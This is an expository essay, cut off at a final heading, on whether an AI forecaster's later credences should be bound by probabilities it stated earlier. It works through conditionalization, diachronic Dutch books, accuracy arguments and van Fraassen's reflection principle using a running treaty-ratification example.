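# Should an AI system's later credences be bound by probabilities it stated earlier?

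## What an earlier probability could commit an AI system to

An AI system that gives probabilities for future events will often be asked the same question twice, and its answers will often differ. Cross-time consistency is whatever agreement someone requires between the two answers. Philosophers have argued for half a century about how consistent over time a rational person must be. Researchers now raise the same issue about language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots and forecasting agents and can state a probability as easily as any other phrase.

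### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core rules that most Bayesians accept. The first, probabilism, applies to credences held at a single time. Credences across a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any claim must equal the total for the possibilities in which it is true. The second, conditionalization, governs how credences should change over time.

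On Monday a system gives a probability of 0.5 that a parliamentary committee will approve a treaty, 0.7 that parliament will ratify it if the committee approves, and 0.1 that parliament will ratify it if the committee does not. The last two figures are conditional probabilities, which are probabilities for one claim assuming that another is true. The conditional probability of H given E is the probability that H and E are both true, divided by the probability of E. Together, the three figures give an overall probability of ratification of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. On Friday the committee approves the treaty.

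| Possibility | Monday | Friday, after conditionalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, then ratification | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Approval, no ratification | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| No approval, ratification anyway | 0.05 | 0 |
| No approval, no ratification | 0.45 | 0 |

When a system learns E and nothing more, it conditionalizes by setting its new credence in H to its earlier conditional probability of H given E. Here, it sets the probabilities of the possibilities that the vote rules out to zero and multiplies the rest by 2, so that they again sum to 1. The ratio of 0.35 to 0.15 stays the same because both of those possibilities include approval, so learning only that approval occurred gives no reason to favor one over the other.

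The words "and nothing more" matter. Suppose the committee approved the treaty only after striking out its main clause. The relevant figure would then be the probability of ratification given approval without that clause, which the system did not state on Monday.

None of this shows whether 0.70 was a good forecast. Evaluators commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. If parliament ratifies, 0.70 scores 0.09 and 0.40 scores 0.36. If it refuses, the scores are 0.49 and 0.16. A consistency check instead compares answers with each other, so it can run before anyone knows the outcome, but consistency guarantees very little about accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster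 who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%, and whose forecasts are perfectly consistent but useless.

### Four ways Monday could constrain Friday

The system could not be required to keep its earlier number as a general rule. Friday's answer would have to be 0.40 because Monday's was, which would make the committee's vote irrelevant. Stable answers do matter to anyone who has already acted on one, such as an exporter who signed a contract based on Monday's figure. The rule is also more plausible if nothing relevant happened between Monday and Friday, since a jump from 0.40 to 0.70 then looks arbitrary. Conditionalization, read literally, does not forbid the jump, because it covers only what to do when new evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual repair, which is to treat an uneventful week as one in which the system learned only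 a logical truth. A logical truth rules nothing out, so every credence stays the same.

Holding the system to its plan gives 0.70 instead. The relevant figure from Monday is now the conditional probability, and the test is whether the system responded to the vote as its Monday figures implied. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for a Blackwell companion to epistemology, traces this rule to the idea that learning should reflect past suppositions.

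The earlier probability could place two separate demands on the system. On Monday, any plan it has for the event of approval should be a plan to move to 0.70. On Friday, it should carry out that plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the major arguments for conditionalization support the first demand and leave open whether one must follow through. Some of those arguments use Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. According to the encyclopedia's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the problem even in these cases is planning ahead to depart from one's own conditional probabilities, not having different levels of confidence at different times. So a system that stated 0.70-if-approved on Monday and then answers 0.55 on Friday may have been coherent on both days, and a further argument is needed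 to show that its failure to follow through was a mistake.

A looser commitment concerns the expected value of the later credence. On Monday the system cannot know how the committee will vote, but its figures already determine its average Friday credence: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40, the same as its Monday credence. This is called the martingale property. The expected later credence equals the present one, so the system cannot foresee the direction of revision. If it could work out on Monday that its Friday credence would average 0.50, it would seem to have reason to raise its credence immediately. Van Fraassen's reflection principle leads to the same requirement. It says that one's present credence in a claim, given that one's later credence in it will be r, should be r.

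A credence can be more likely to rise than to fall without breaking the property, as long as the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero. For example, a credence of 0.40 could have a three-in-four chance of rising to 0.50 and a one-in-four chance of falling to 0.10.

The expectation is also much more permissive than the plan. A system that conditionalizes on whichever result arrives will satisfy it, but so will a system that answers 0.60 after approval and 0.20 after refusal, or one that ignores the vote and repeats 0.40. A single Friday answer therefore shows very little. Given Monday's 0.5 for approval, a low enough answer after refusal could balance any answer up to 0.80 after approval, so only a higher answer would violate the expectation by itself. The expectation concerns the system's habit of revising, and whether someone could have predicted which way its answers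 would drift. Testing this requires either many questions or the system's answers for the vote results that didn't occur.

Finally, Monday's probabilities might not commit the system to anything. Time-slice Bayesians, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, hold that the credences one should have at any time depend solely on one's total evidence at that time. Friday's evidence may well support 0.70. But if everything the system knows on Friday, including the vote and how individual legislators are leaning, supports 0.55, then on this view it should answer 0.55, even though its conditional probability on Monday was 0.70. If the system has an earlier answer on file, it can still use that answer as evidence, as it could another forecaster's opinion.

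### Two deadlines, one time

Some mistakes look like cross-time inconsistency because the questions mention different dates. Suppose the system says on Monday that parliament has a 0.45 probability of ratifying a treaty by June and a 0.40 probability of ratifying it by December. A treaty ratified by June is also ratified by December, so the December probability cannot be lower. This is a failure of same-time consistency, which requires answers given at one time on the same information to follow the probability rules. If the system had given the June figure on Monday and the December figure on Friday, after the committee postponed its hearing, both figures could be entirely reasonable.

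Probabilities count as stated at the "same time" if they are based on the same information, even if they come from different conversations. Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen language models on stock returns, asking each question in a separate session with no access to the others. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave 0.4000 to the next return falling in a certain range, 0.3833 to the neighboring range, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The combined figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. The sessions all had the same sixty days of price history, so new information could not explain the difference.

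### Does the system have a credence to be consistent with?

A person who moves from 0.40 to 0.70 usually remembers the first figure and is clearly the same person who gave it. An AI system may not remember its earlier figure, and it may be unclear whether the same system gave it, but the written record is often far better. Developers can log a forecasting agent's probability at every stage of its research. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), an agent working on whether a price would reach $188 in a given week began at 0.98 after finding a reported daily high of $189.33. Its probability fell to 0.58, then 0.47, then 0.45 as it reconsidered whether that high qualified and consulted a market price that favored No. Such a log makes it easy to compare the agent's probabilities over time. It is less useful for checking whether the agent updated as it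 had planned, because there is no earlier conditional probability to hold it to unless someone also asked at the outset what it would answer if the high turned out not to qualify.

A stated probability is the number a system gives when asked, while a held credence would be a state of the system itself, which the number might reflect well, badly or not at all. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that language models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if they do, researchers' techniques for measuring them may not track the truth.

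One can estimate a model's credence from the probabilities it computes for its next words instead of from the number it states. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose asking the model whether a claim is true, adding up the probabilities of all affirmative replies, and dividing by the combined probability of affirmative and negative replies. If affirmative replies receive 0.60, negative ones 0.20 and evasions the rest, this method gives a credence of 0.75. The model might not write "75%" if a user asked it for a percentage.

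Another approach starts from behavior. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave a model sixteen different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They tested whether a single hidden number per case could predict the answers. For highly capable models it predicted them well, ranking cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The plain stated probability was a good measure of the hidden number in the best models, where it recovered over 90% of the hidden number's predictive performance, but it was a significantly worse measure in weak models.

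Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tried a different test on clinical diagnosis. If a stated probability sums up everything a model has worked out about a patient's condition, an observer who knows that probability should not predict the true diagnosis any better after also learning what the model decided about the patient in a separate session. Knowing the decisions did improve predictions, though only a little for the strongest models.

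These results make it reasonable to treat a capable model's stated probability as an imperfect report of something that also guides its decisions. But neither experiment followed a case from one day to another, so they don't show that whatever a stated 0.40 reflected on Monday was still there on Friday. A repeated 0.40 on Friday wouldn't show it either. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in a game of twenty questions, where a model must secretly choose an object and stick to it. The model's internal choice drifts to a different object while its answers remain consistent with one another.

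It is also unclear what would hold the earlier credence. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, lists three candidates: the base model, the model together with a particular system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives it), and the model together with an entire conversation history. If the conversation history is part of the believer, then a new conversation on Friday involves a new believer, unless a memory feature carries over Monday's text. The boundary between conversations seems to matter in practice. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities elicited in different conversations often broke basic probability rules, while stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. If the developer replaces the model with a new version between Monday and Friday, even the base model is different.

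A model's stated probability often changes even within a single day, when a user asks the same question again with the same information. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) models this variation, called readout noise, as random error around an underlying belief. Smolin and Wilder give some reason to doubt that all of it is error. They had two models reason about a case several times, then drew several probabilities from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation among answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two runs on Monday may therefore arrive at different credences, and there may be no fact about which one Friday's answer should match.

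For some purposes, one can work with a system's outputs alone. In *BASIL*, a study of models that defer too much to their users, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) treat stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments" and assume nothing about inner states. They ask a model for its initial probability and for how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. They then calculate the revised probability these answers imply and compare it with the one the model gives. In the treaty example, Monday's figures imply that approval has a probability of 0.875 if parliament is going to ratify (0.35 ÷ 0.40) and 0.25 if it isn't (0.15 ÷ 0.60). Combining these with the initial 0.40 by Bayes' rule again gives a revised probability of 0.70. A user can run this comparison on any system that answers the questions, whether or not it has credences. If the system answers 0.55 on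 Friday, its figures are inconsistent, but the user still has to find out whether the error lies in Friday's answer or in one of Monday's.

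## Betting and accuracy arguments for revising as planned

Philosophers have used arguments from betting and from accuracy to defend the view that Monday's probability of 0.70, conditional on approval, should settle the plan for Friday. The betting argument is older. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It treats credences as prices, so an agent with a credence of 0.70 in a claim will buy or sell, for 0.70, a contract that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise.

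### A sure loss for the half-hearted system

Take a system with the Monday figures from the treaty example: 0.5 for approval by the committee, 0.7 for ratification if the committee approves, and 0.1 for ratification if it refuses. Suppose the system has also settled on a half-hearted rule. If the committee approves, it will answer only 0.50. On Monday a bookmaker sells it three contracts, following the recipe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

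- a contract that pays 1 if the committee approves and parliament then ratifies, which the system considers 0.35 likely and buys for 0.35
- a contract that pays 0.70 if the committee refuses, which costs 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35
- a side bet that pays 0.20 if the committee approves, which costs 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

The first two contracts together amount to a conditional bet that costs 0.70 and pays 1 if ratification follows approval. If the committee refuses, the system gets its 0.70 back. If the committee approves, the bookmaker offers the system 0.50 on Friday for an ordinary contract on ratification. By then the system considers that price fair, so it sells.

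| | Committee approves | Committee refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet, bought at 0.70 | −0.70, and +1 if parliament ratifies | 0 (money back) |
| Contract on ratification, sold at 0.50 | +0.50, and −1 if parliament ratifies | no trade |
| Side bet on approval, bought at 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Parliament's decision doesn't affect the total, because the contract the system bought and the one it sold cancel out. The side bet only spreads the loss across approval and refusal. Without it, the system would lose 0.20 after approval and nothing after refusal. In general, the sure loss equals the gap between the planned answer and the conditional probability, multiplied by the probability of the evidence (here 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10). A gap in either direction produces a sure loss. If the system's rule raised its credence to 0.80 after approval, the bookmaker would reverse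 all the bets and make 0.05.

A system that keeps its probability at 0.40 whatever the committee does is worse off. It buys the conditional bet at 0.70 and sells it at 0.40, and with a side bet of stake 0.30, costing 0.15, it loses 0.15 either way. The bookmaker can also add a second set of trades on refusal, where 0.40 is too high. The system then sells a bet conditional on refusal at 0.10 and buys it back at 0.40. With both sets of trades, the system loses 0.30 whichever way the vote goes, and the bookmaker doesn't need the side bets. So the argument for following the plan is also an argument against freezing the probability, even though a frozen probability leaves the steadiest possible record.

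Meeting the martingale property isn't enough to avoid a sure loss either. A system that would answer 0.60 after approval and 0.20 after refusal has that property, but it would buy at 0.70 and sell at 0.60 if the committee approves, and sell at 0.10 and buy at 0.20 if it refuses, losing 0.10 either way. The Dutch book argument therefore supports following the whole plan, which is a stricter requirement than having no foreseeable drift.

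### Why a system that conditionalizes is safe

The argument would prove little if every possible plan led to a sure loss. The encyclopedia credits Brian Skyrms with the converse theorem, that an agent who follows conditionalization isn't open to a Dutch book of this kind. If the system will answer 0.70 after approval and 0.10 after refusal, any bet it considers fair on Friday is also fair by Monday's credences, given that result of the vote. The Monday and Friday bets together then have an expected value of at least zero by Monday's credences. Bets that lost money in every possible outcome would have a negative expected value, so these can't guarantee a loss.

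This protection depends on what the bookmaker knows. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes someone who thinks a cricket match has a ½ probability of being cancelled and later raises this to ¾, perhaps because storm clouds have gathered. A bookmaker who knew about the change in advance could buy a bet on cancellation from this person at 0.50 and sell it back at 0.75. He could profit in the same way from anyone whose credence changed, including a treaty system that went from 0.40 to 0.70 as planned. Mahtani therefore lets the bookmaker know only the agent's current credences, which he may check again as time passes.

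Lewis's argument also assumes that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, as with approval and refusal. Dmitri Gallow showed that if they overlap, a bookmaker can exploit someone who does conditionalize. Suppose that two committees are examining the treaty, and that on Friday the system will hear about one that approved it. On Monday it gives 0.25 to approval by the first committee alone, 0.25 to approval by the second alone and 0.50 to approval by both. If it hears that the first committee approved and conditionalizes, its credence in approval by both rises to 0.50 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.67. News about the second committee would have the same effect, so the rise is certain in advance. The bookmaker can therefore buy a bet on approval by both from the system at 0.50 and sell it back at 0.67.

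The system's mistake is to ignore how the news was selected. It has learned that someone told it about the first committee and not the second. If its source would flip a coin to choose which approval to report when both committees had approved, conditionalizing on the report leaves the credence at 0.50, and the two possible reports do form a partition. Forecasting agents that read whatever articles a search returns are often in a similar position. The argument supports conditionalizing for them only if they account for what else the search might have returned.

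Another assumption is that whatever the system learns is true. Suppose a news site wrongly reports that the committee approved, and both the bookmaker and the half-hearted system believe it. The bookmaker pays the system 0.50 for a contract on ratification. When the truth comes out, the system gets its 0.70 back, loses 0.10 on the side bet and keeps the 0.50, leaving it 0.40 ahead unless parliament ratifies anyway. According to Pettigrew (2020), Michael Rescorla noticed this assumption in the standard arguments. Rescorla constructed a Dutch book that doesn't need it, and Pettigrew removed the assumption from one of the accuracy arguments below in a similar way.

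### Escaping the bookmaker

The bookmaker in the treaty example has to know the system's rule on Monday. He sets the side bet at 0.20 because he knows the system will answer 0.50 after approval, and if the rule overshot, he would have to take the opposite side of every bet. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker cannot set up a guaranteed loss in advance for an agent with no rule. If the system has no view on Monday about how it will respond to approval, and then happens to answer 0.50 on Friday, it has still violated conditionalization.

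A bookmaker doesn't always need the system to follow a firm rule. If the system assigns a definite probability to deviating in a particular way, he can add a bet that he wins if the system doesn't change its credence as expected. According to the encyclopedia, though, the argument doesn't oblige an agent to assign such a probability.

It isn't clear whether a language model has a rule in the relevant sense, because it may have formed no plan on Monday. But its developer can give a copy of the model an invented report of the committee's approval and see what it answers, so an outsider might know how the model will respond even if it has never stated a plan. Readout noise makes this knowledge less useful to a bookmaker. If the model's answers after approval scatter around 0.50, he can expect a profit on average, but not the guaranteed profit that a Dutch book requires.

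An agent that does have a rule can protect itself by thinking ahead. Maher (1992) made this point in *Diachronic Rationality* about a related Dutch book, but it applies here too. On Monday the half-hearted system can calculate from the table that it would lose 0.10 by buying the three contracts and nothing by declining them, so it should decline. Maher compares the later trade to a tax. Someone who thinks rain is 50% likely can still refuse an even-money bet on it if the government taxes winnings and gives no relief for losses. If the system isn't sure that the bookmaker will come back on Friday, buying the contracts may be reasonable, but then the loss is no longer certain.

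Under Maher's reply, the system avoids losing money by turning down contracts that it considers fairly priced, only because it expects to misprice one of them on Friday. This suggests that losing money is not the main problem. A bookmaker who took the other side of every bet would give the same system a sure gain of 0.10, and a system that only answers questions and never bets has no money at stake.

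Many defenders of Dutch book arguments therefore treat the bets as a way to expose an inconsistency. Given approval, a ratification contract is worth 0.70 according to the half-hearted system's credences on Monday, but 0.50 according to its rule. The encyclopedia counts this as a kind of inconsistency, but a weaker one than breaking the probability axioms, because the system only plans to adopt the 0.50 value.

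### Christensen's couple

David Christensen argued in 1991 that a sure loss from bets made at two different times needn't reveal any fault. He imagined that he thinks rain is 25% likely and his wife thinks it is 50% likely. A bookmaker offers him a bet in which he wins $1 if it stays dry and pays $3 if it rains. He considers it fair and accepts. The bookmaker then offers his wife a bet in which she wins $2 if it rains and pays $2 if it stays dry, and she accepts too. If it rains, the couple loses $3 and wins $2. If it stays dry, they win $1 and lose $2. Either way they are $1 poorer, but neither is irrational, and neither has to adopt the other's opinion about the weather. Christensen concluded that an agent's earlier and later credences don't have to fit together either.

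Darrell Rowbottom replied that a couple with a joint account would be irrational to go on making such bets when they could easily talk to each other first. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, take a position between the two, arguing that credences should fit together whenever their holders share a goal and can coordinate, whether the holders are two people or one person at two times. In the parking lot, the couple can disagree about rain without harm. Once they start shopping for that evening's dinner, one may buy strawberries and cheese for a picnic while the other buys a roast to eat by the fire, and they will have wasted money whatever the weather.

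The condition can also fail within a single life. Easwaran and Stern discuss people whose memory fails, and they mention Saul, whose values changed on the road to Damascus and who might reasonably see his earlier self as a competitor. On this account, conditionalization isn't a universal rule, and an AI system's reasons to follow it depend on how people use the system. A forecasting agent that keeps a log and manages one client's investments all week has a continuing goal and a way to coordinate. Two sessions of the same model that serve different users and share no memory usually have neither.

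Christensen's comparison also fits some violations better than others. On Monday the half-hearted system has both the conditional probability of 0.70 and the rule that leads to 0.50, whereas neither member of the couple gives rain both 25% and 50%. Anyone who excuses the system would have to accept planning to act against one's own conditional probabilities. A system that had no rule on Monday and then answered 0.50 on Friday is much more like the couple.

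Another reason some philosophers distrust the method is that van Fraassen used it to defend the reflection principle, which has convincing counterexamples. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla argues that one can reject the Dutch book argument for reflection and keep the one for conditionalization, because only the reflection argument needs a bookmaker who is never wrong about the agent's later credence. He leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds.

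### Expected accuracy

Accuracy arguments evaluate plans for revising credences by how close to the truth an agent can expect them to bring its credences, instead of by bets. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) consider plans that specify which credences to adopt for each possible piece of evidence. The agent uses its present credences to calculate each plan's expected inaccuracy and chooses the plan with the lowest. Greaves and Wallace prove that this plan is always to conditionalize if the measure of inaccuracy is strictly proper, as the Brier score is. A measure is strictly proper if an agent with any given credence expects a better score from stating that credence than from stating any other number.

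If the probability that the treaty is ratified is p and the system answers q, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects uncertainty that no answer can remove, and the second is the penalty for answering something other than p. Under Monday's credences, p is 0.7 after approval and 0.1 after refusal.

| Plan (answer after approval / after refusal) | Expected score after approval | Expected score after refusal | Overall |
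|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize (0.70 / 0.10) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| No foreseeable drift (0.60 / 0.20) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Half-hearted (0.50 / 0.10) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Frozen (0.40 / 0.40) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Lower scores are better, so conditionalizing again ranks first and the frozen number last. The penalty grows with the square of the deviation from the plan, so small deviations raise the expected score very little. A system that moved to 0.65 after approval instead of 0.70 would raise its expected score by only about 0.001. A check that flags every such deviation may flag faults that hardly affect accuracy.

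In 1976, Peter Brown proved a similar result about the usefulness of decisions rather than accuracy. For example, an exporter might decide after the vote whether to sign a contract that earns 40 if parliament ratifies and loses 60 if it doesn't. Signing makes sense at any probability above 0.60. If the exporter relies on a system that conditionalizes, they sign after approval, and the expected profit by Monday's credences, given approval, is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10. With the half-hearted system, the exporter sees 0.50 and doesn't sign. Brown showed that every plan other than conditionalizing does worse, by the agent's own credences, for some set of options like this.

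All of this relies on Monday's credences. If the committee approves and parliament then rejects the treaty, the half-hearted system scores 0.25, which is better than the 0.49 scored by the one that conditionalized. The half-hearted plan was a poor gamble according to the system's own credences, but poor gambles sometimes pay off, and taking one is not contradictory. Some decision theorists also reject the rule of choosing whatever has the best expected value, usually because they think it reasonable to give extra weight to bad outcomes.

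### Accuracy whatever happens

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, score an agent's initial credences and its plan together by adding the inaccuracy of those credences to the inaccuracy of the later credences the plan produces. They prove that for every combination that doesn't conditionalize, there is one that does and has a lower total in every possible outcome, so the argument doesn't depend on how likely the outcomes are.

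The frozen system provides a simplified example. We can score three of its probabilities: 0.50 for approval, 0.35 for approval followed by ratification, and the 0.40 that it will give to ratification if the committee approves. We can then compare them with 0.54, 0.2646 and 0.49. The second set is consistent with conditionalization, because 0.2646 ÷ 0.54 = 0.49. In the first set, the same division gives 0.70, not 0.40. If the committee refuses, only the first two numbers in each set are scored.

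| Outcome | Frozen system (0.50, 0.35, 0.40) | Alternative (0.54, 0.2646, 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.3725 | 0.3616 |
| Approval, no ratification | 0.5325 | 0.5217 |
| Approval, then ratification | 1.0325 | 1.0125 |

The improvements are small, but there is one in every row. The frozen system can calculate that its numbers could have been closer to the truth, whatever it believes about the committee or parliament. Pettigrew and Briggs think this makes failing to plan to conditionalize inconsistent, not merely unwise.

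Their theorem also stated that no combination that follows the probability rules and conditionalizes can be improved in this way. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, gives a counterexample involving evidence to which the agent had given zero probability. The usual formula for a conditional probability then divides zero by zero, so any response counts as conditionalizing. A system that gave approval zero probability on Monday could plan to respond to news of approval by becoming certain that the committee had refused. Another plan would be more accurate if the committee did approve and equally accurate otherwise. Nielsen repairs the argument by requiring a plan to give full credence to whatever the agent learns.

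A more basic objection is to adding up the accuracy scores. Easwaran and Stern show that Christensen's couple is a problem here too. If one person has a credence of 0.4 in a claim and another has 0.6, their Brier scores, where lower is more accurate, add up to 0.52 whether the claim is true or false. If both had 0.5, the total would be 0.50. Any two people who disagree could similarly improve their total accuracy, but it hardly follows that two competing researchers must agree. Pettigrew and Briggs say they aren't sure how to settle the matter with a skeptic who cares only about accuracy at a single time.

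*All About Actual Accuracy Dominance*, a later paper that uses the corrected theorem, offers a way around the objection. The agent has its credences and its plan at the same time, so the sum combines two kinds of attitude rather than attitudes from two different times. The comparison with a couple then no longer supports the objection, but the conclusion applies only to Monday. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, also cast doubt on the view that accuracy is the only thing of value in a set of credences. If that view is wrong, both accuracy arguments would be weaker.

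### Changing the plan or changing the credences

In the dominance example, the better alternative changed all three numbers, Monday's credences as well as the plan. This fits Pettigrew and Briggs's aim of proving that the combination of credences and plan is at fault. The half-hearted system can remove the fault by planning to answer 0.70 after approval. It can also keep its planned answer of 0.50 and lower its conditional probability to match, which reduces its overall Monday probability of ratification from 0.40 to 0.30. Either change protects it from the bookmaker. Greaves and Wallace's argument is less flexible because it takes Monday's credences as given and uses them to identify the best plan.

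Making credences consistent can make some of them less reasonable. Susan Vineberg notes that someone stuck with an unreasonable attitude may have to choose between making other attitudes consistent with it and keeping those others reasonable. If the system's 0.70 came from misreading the treaty's ratification rules, and its evidence supports 0.50, changing the plan to 0.70 would make the system consistent but its Friday answer less reasonable.

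The betting and accuracy arguments are both ways of assessing the plan in advance, and a system that planned to move to 0.70 but answered 0.55 on Friday had a faultless plan. Pettigrew and Briggs think its Monday and Friday credences are faulty as a pair, but they don't conclude that the system has to revise Friday's answer. They compare the case to buying cinema tickets on Saturday morning and selling them to a friend that afternoon at a slight loss. Never buying the tickets would have been cheaper whatever happened, but someone who has changed their mind about the film can still be right to sell. Whether Monday's plan still has authority after the vote is a separate question.

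## The reflection principle and its counterexamples

Bas van Fraassen introduced the reflection principle in his 1984 article "Belief and the Will". The principle constrains a system's present credences rather than its later ones. If the system supposes on Monday that its credence in ratification will be 0.70 on Friday, then on that supposition it should give ratification a credence of 0.70. In symbols, if P is the present credence, P₊ the later one and H a proposition, P(H | P₊(H) = r) = r.

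Under the reflection principle, the earlier self defers to the later one, as someone might defer to a friend who is about to read the relevant documents. The principle doesn't require the later self to defer to the earlier one. A system that says 0.40 on Monday and 0.55 on Friday could only have violated the principle on Monday, by not trusting the answers it thought it might give later.

### From deference to the martingale property

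On Monday the treaty system expects to be at 0.70 or 0.10 on Friday, with equal probability. By the probability rules, its Monday credence in ratification is

0.5 × P(ratification | Friday's credence is 0.70) + 0.5 × P(ratification | Friday's credence is 0.10).

Reflection sets the two conditional probabilities to 0.70 and 0.10, so the sum equals the average Friday credence, 0.40. The same substitution works for any list of later credences, so an agent that satisfies reflection always has the martingale property.

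The reverse doesn't hold, because a system can satisfy the martingale property and still violate reflection. It could give ratification 0.50 on the assumption that Friday's credence will be 0.70, and 0.30 on the assumption that it will be 0.10. These figures also average 0.40, so the system can't foresee which way its credence will move. But it expects to overreact, changing its credence more than the new information warrants in either direction.

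The half-hearted system from the betting argument also violates reflection if it knows its own rule. Its Friday credence will be 0.50 if and only if the committee approves, so reflection requires its Monday credence given approval to be 0.50, but that credence is 0.70. Its average Friday credence is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30, which is below Monday's 0.40. A system that plans to conditionalize has no such gap, but Rescorla points out that this is guaranteed only if the system is certain on Monday that it will conditionalize and that it will know its own credence on Friday.

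### Betting on one's own later credence

Van Fraassen's original argument for the principle was a Dutch book in which the system's later credence has the role that the committee's vote had earlier. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.5 to the event that its credence in ratification will be 0.9 tomorrow, but gives ratification a probability of only 0.6 conditional on that event. Today a bookmaker pays the system 0.60 for a contract that pays 1 if parliament ratifies, on the condition that the sale is cancelled unless the system's credence is 0.9 tomorrow. The system also pays him 0.15 for a side bet that pays 0.30 if its credence is 0.9 tomorrow. Both trades are fair by the system's credences today.

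If tomorrow's credence is 0.9, the bookmaker sells the system a ratification contract for 0.90, which the system now considers fair. The system has already sold the same contract for 0.60, so it loses 0.30 whatever parliament does. It gains 0.15 on the side bet, so its net loss is 0.15. If tomorrow's credence is anything else, the first sale lapses, the bookmaker offers nothing more, and the system loses the 0.15 it paid for the side bet. As before, the loss is the gap times the probability, here 0.3 × 0.5.

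In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen stopped relying on this argument because he had come to think it depended on an oversimplified model of decisions. He instead defended the principle with the example of a weather forecaster, who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure overnight for the morning bulletin. Someone who studies his data and training manual finds that every possible overnight reading will bring the figure below 20%. A listener deciding that evening whether to take an umbrella would normally treat the evening figure as the best available estimate of the morning one, but here it can't be. The two figures also can't both be right over the long run, because rain can't follow both about fifty and fewer than twenty of a hundred such nights. Van Fraassen thinks a forecaster who learned this about his own procedures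 and didn't mind would have forgotten what forecasts are for.

Van Fraassen draws a more general principle from the forecaster, that one's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions that one thinks one might come to have. This principle covers expected values as well as credences, which lets him recover the original principle from it. It looks much weaker than the original only because it seems to forbid nothing but numbers outside the range. For example, a deal might pay the system 0.10 if parliament ratifies, cost it 0.90 if parliament doesn't, and be void unless tomorrow's credence is 0.9. The system is sure to value this deal at zero tomorrow, because either the deal is void or its value is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0. But today the system in the Dutch book values it at 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.90) = −0.15. This is outside the range of its possible later valuations, which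 contains only zero, and 0.15 is also the amount the bookmaker could take.

### Stating a probability as a commitment

Van Fraassen connected reflection with voluntarism, a view about what people do when they state a probability. Green and Hitchcock's *Reflections on reflection* (1994) contrasts voluntarism with descriptivism. Descriptivists hold that someone who says "I'm 40% confident of ratification" is merely describing themselves, as if reporting their temperature, while voluntarists hold that the speaker is making a commitment, much like a promise.

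In one of van Fraassen's examples, a man proposes marriage, and the woman answers that she fully intends to marry him and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage when nothing beyond the person's control gets in the way. Both statements may be true, but by treating her own intention as a statistic, she has stopped speaking as someone who intends to marry him. Van Fraassen compares this with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It will rain tomorrow, and I don't believe that it will" could easily be true, yet nobody can coherently assert it. Van Fraassen considers a violation of reflection incoherent in the same broad sense, because the agent is talking about its future opinions as if they belonged to someone else.

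Maher accepts that a credence is a kind of commitment but thinks it covers much less. Someone who thinks parliament is more likely than not to ratify is committed, if offered the choice now, to taking a bet that pays a dollar if it ratifies over one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Changing their mind tomorrow doesn't break that commitment. Maher therefore suggests that a person who violates reflection is more like someone who says, with perfect integrity, that they would be foolish to decide to marry you than like someone who admits they might break a marriage vow.

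For an AI system's published forecasts, the two views suggest different duties. If a published 0.40 only describes the system, a later 0.70 shows that the system has changed, and the publisher's only duty is to report both numbers correctly. If the 0.40 is a commitment, it is a commitment to revise only in ways the publisher already endorses, and to publish a number today that takes account of every revision it can foresee. The number may still change, because reflection doesn't fix the later answer. It's doubtful that a language model can make a commitment, but the company that sells its forecasts can, and van Fraassen's weather forecaster has his obligations because of his job. A customer could hold a forecasting service to this standard without deciding whether the model believes what it says.

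### Drink, drugs, forgetting and the sirens

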